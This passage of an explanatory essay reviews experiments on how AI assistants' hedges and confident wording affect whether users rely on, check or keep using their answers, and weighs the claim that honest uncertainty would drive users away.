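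People who can look things up are in a better position. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

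| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

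First-person hedges raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. The four-point rise with impersonal hedges was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge.

The random hedges must have helped by leading participants to find better information. The AI was right exactly half the time, so if participants had simply disagreed with it more often, they would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Self-reports from the first-person group support this explanation. Participants in that group said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

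Hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, 33% of participants who saw no hedges answered correctly, compared with 65% of those who had no AI. In the first-person group, 52% answered correctly when the AI's wrong answer carried a hedge and 44% when it didn't. That 44% is higher than the 33% among participants who saw no hedges, so seeing some hedges may have made people warier of every answer. Kim and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

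Hedging a right answer lowered the share of correct responses from 92% to 89% in the group that saw first-person hedges, and from 95% to 83% in the group that saw impersonal ones. Random hedges are a harsh test because a calibrated assistant would hedge fewer right answers.

### Putting hedges in the right places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much it matters which answers are hedged. In its puzzle task, a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern, so "the pink piece" may describe several of them. The researchers showed recorded turns from earlier games to 210 people in Britain, who decided whether to accept each placement. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

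Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

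The original messages did not help people catch errors, because the AI often just repeated the person's vague description. When the AI instead stated exactly which piece it had placed, acceptance of wrong placements fell by 21 percentage points, and acceptance of correct ones did not fall. These statements gave people something to check, even though they were not hedges.

For the third version, the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged placements fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of right placements went from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change. These participants caught errors about as well as those who could see the board. No real assistant could hedge this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong, so the result is an upper limit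 on what hedging could achieve here.

In the fourth, more realistic version, the researchers asked the AI how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. Compared with the description alone, these hedges had no significant effect on what people accepted. Acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance. Acceptance of correct placements that were mistakenly hedged fell from 87% to 49%, but there were only 13 such turns and the researchers did not test this drop separately.

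The AI's hedges in the puzzle study were almost random, which explains the result. Of the placements it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all its placements. Its confidence on the turns in this study did not distinguish right placements from wrong ones at all. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were much better at making this distinction, and there the matched wording helped. The puzzle result is therefore a warning about hedges based on a poor signal, and it doesn't show that a model's own uncertainty is useless in general.

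False alarms become a bigger problem as an assistant gets more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median, they would hedge 57% to 68% of their wrong placements and 41% to 48% of their right ones. An assistant with an equally weak uncertainty signal that got 90 of 100 answers right would hedge about six of its ten errors and about 40 of its right answers. A user who checked every hedged answer would usually find nothing wrong, and would probably stop checking.

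Assistants' ordinary hedges are often this poorly placed. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) collected people's ratings of how confident various phrases sound and trained a small program to score other sentences the same way, counting a refusal as zero confidence. On two sets of factual questions, the chance that a right answer from GPT-5-mini sounded more confident than a wrong one was only 54% on one set and 57% on the other. Telling the model to hedge when unsure raised these figures to 60% and 67%.

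On the harder SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini did much better, at 76% without the instruction and 81% with it. Refusals probably explain part of that, since the model declined most SimpleQA questions in Kalai and colleagues' test. Tao and colleagues measured only the wording, so their figures don't show how much users would have relied on the answers.

### Answers without a hedge

People seem to treat an answer with no hedge as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues gave 25 Americans difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only how an AI's answer began. The participants then chose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time, whether it began emphatically ("I'm certain it's") or plainly ("The answer is"). When it began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

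A default norm relies on this. It also means that an assistant that never hedges is in effect claiming to be sure of everything.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test with three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person judged 30 answers in each language. The table shows how often they relied on emphatic answers, and how often such answers from GPT-4o were wrong in a separate test on exam questions.

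| Language | Relied on emphatic answers | Emphatic GPT-4o answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% |
| French | 55% | 16% |
| German | 62% | 15% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the two columns to estimate the risk that a user relies on a confident error, which gives 7% for English and 12% for Japanese. These estimates are rough because they assume that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, and because they combine reliance on geography trivia with error rates on exam questions. Despite the paper's title, relying on GPT-4o's emphatic answers was usually sensible, since at least 84% of them were right in every language in the table. The risk was far greater with a small Llama model, whose emphatic answers were wrong 38% of the time in English and 70% in Japanese.

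Japanese speakers hedge often in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, with hedges making up 59% of its expressions of confidence. But the study's bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges gave less protection than an English-speaking developer would expect. This fits the idea that people take hedges less seriously when everybody uses them, although the languages differ in other ways too, and the study didn't vary how often people saw hedges.

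### Trust in the source

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) is the best-known test of this, though it doesn't involve AI. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a preregistered replication and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read factual claims on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

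People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or in words. Their trust in the figures and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. This may be because readers can see from a range how wrong the figure could be, but have to guess when they read "somewhat higher or lower".

An assistant that says "I'm not sure" is describing itself, whereas a range around an official unemployment figure describes the limits of a survey and needn't make readers think less of the statisticians. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 21% of the people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting evidence or a difficult question.

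Even so, neither kind of hedge changed how trustworthy people thought the AI was: all three groups rated its ability, honesty and good intentions about the same. First-person hedges made participants trust particular answers less, as intended. They also made participants less keen to use the system, so wanting to use a source evidently depends on more than thinking it trustworthy. A few participants explained the hedges cynically, for instance by saying that the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. The researchers had wondered whether "I'm not sure" would make the AI seem more like a person, but participants' ratings of this did not change.

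Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites Kim and colleagues in recommending first-person hedges to reduce overreliance. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that…", which goes beyond the cited evidence because Kim and colleagues tested no percentages. Microsoft sensibly adds that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with the product's users.

### Stakes, expertise and repeated use

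None of these AI experiments varied the stakes. Kim and colleagues chose medical questions because errors in medicine can be serious, but the participants weren't asking about their own health. In the other studies, the most anyone could lose was points in a game. The experiments therefore don't show whether a worried patient would be more likely to check a hedged answer more carefully than these participants did, or to accept the answer and ignore the hedge.

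Steyvers and colleagues provide a little evidence on expertise. They asked participants how well they would do on each exam subject without help. Those who expected to get more than half the questions right were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers, with a calibration error of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the others. But people often misjudge their own knowledge, and few of these participants were specialists. A doctor reading a hedged diagnosis knows other possibilities and can order a test, so hedges could be more useful to experts than this result suggests.

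Most of the studies were also short, and how someone responds to eight questions in one sitting may not predict what they do after a year. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing repeated use. They had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of the capital-city game and told them after each round how their decision had turned out. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero.

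When the AI was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, people learned over about 20 rounds to rely on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. In this setting, at least, practice made people pay more attention to hedges.

Two other groups met an AI that misused its wording five times in the first 20 rounds and never again.

| AI's early mistakes | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
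|---|---|---|
| Hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |
| Emphatic wrong answers | 76% | 86% |

People recovered fully after the AI hedged needlessly, but not after it was confidently wrong. After the confident errors, they also began to rely on some hedged answers, although every hedged answer in that game was wrong. They had apparently concluded from a few such errors that the AI's wording didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the result gives developers a reason to worry more about overconfidence than about excessive caution.

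In ordinary use, people rarely get the feedback that made this learning possible. A user who accepts a wrong date may never find out. Without feedback, people could easily stop reading a label that appears on every reply, just as they no longer read the standing notice under ChatGPT's replies. None of these experiments followed users long enough to show whether people also stop reading hedges that vary from answer to answer.

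### Would users leave?

OpenAI's researchers want tests to stop rewarding guesses, so that assistants admit more often that they don't know. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in an essay for The Conversation that this would be bad business. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports Xing's argument that an assistant that repeatedly admitted it couldn't answer would deter users, who like confident answers, even wrong ones. Estimating confidence would also raise costs, because a model might have to produce and compare several answers to each question.

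Some evidence supports Xing. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of how much they wanted to use the AI fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5 when it hedged in the first person, and one participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". Human raters also slightly preferred unhedged texts, and OpenAI decided to cut caveats from GPT-5.3 Instant after user feedback.

All of this is evidence about what people say they like. Kim and colleagues' participants filled in a questionnaire after a single session with a system they would never use again, and they had no other system to choose instead. Raters compare two texts and then go on to the next pair. OpenAI's change shows that some users complained about caveats, but the company published no figures on whether anyone stopped using ChatGPT because of them or came back after the change.

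The objection also assumes that an honest assistant would have to decline very often. It would on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, and few people would keep using an assistant that declined most of their questions. But in OpenAI's check of real ChatGPT conversations, fewer than one in 20 replies from GPT-5's reasoning version contained a major false claim. An assistant would have to decline more often than that to avoid those errors, because it can't tell exactly which replies contain them, but the errors are much rarer than SimpleQA suggests.

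An honest assistant can also hedge instead of declining. The impersonal hedges in Kim and colleagues' study did not reduce people's wish to use the system, even though they appeared on a random half of the answers. They also improved accuracy less, so a developer may have to accept weaker protection against errors to keep the system popular. Well-placed hedges might largely avoid this tradeoff, since in the puzzle study they barely changed how often people accepted right answers.

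Xing's argument about added computing is sound for some methods. Answering a question twice and comparing the results roughly doubles the computing needed, and Steyvers and colleagues had to prompt each model a second time to get an explanation with the right wording. But a model trained to state its confidence, as Damani and colleagues' was, does so in the same reply. Most of the extra computing then happens once, during training, and the rest goes to any text the model adds about its doubts.

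The assumption that users would not mind the errors is the hardest to test. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, which found that an AI's observed accuracy affected whether people accepted its advice more than its stated confidence did. A confident assistant that is often wrong should lose users too if they notice its errors, but if they don't, Xing is probably right that confidence attracts users. Programmers may accept hedging more readily than people asking about history, because a programmer whose code fails finds out within minutes.

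Developers haven't all moved in the direction Xing predicted. The Decoder reports early signs that models are getting better at showing uncertainty and at declining when they can't answer confidently. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon even though it often declines factual questions in Artificial Analysis's test. The release doesn't show that users prefer this behavior, and they may seldom ask questions as obscure as those in the test.

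A developer could directly measure how hedging affects retention by giving random groups of users the same model with or without hedges for several months and counting how many keep using it. The test would need to run long enough for users to discover some of the confident errors, because an assistant that sounds sure is likely to look better in the first week.
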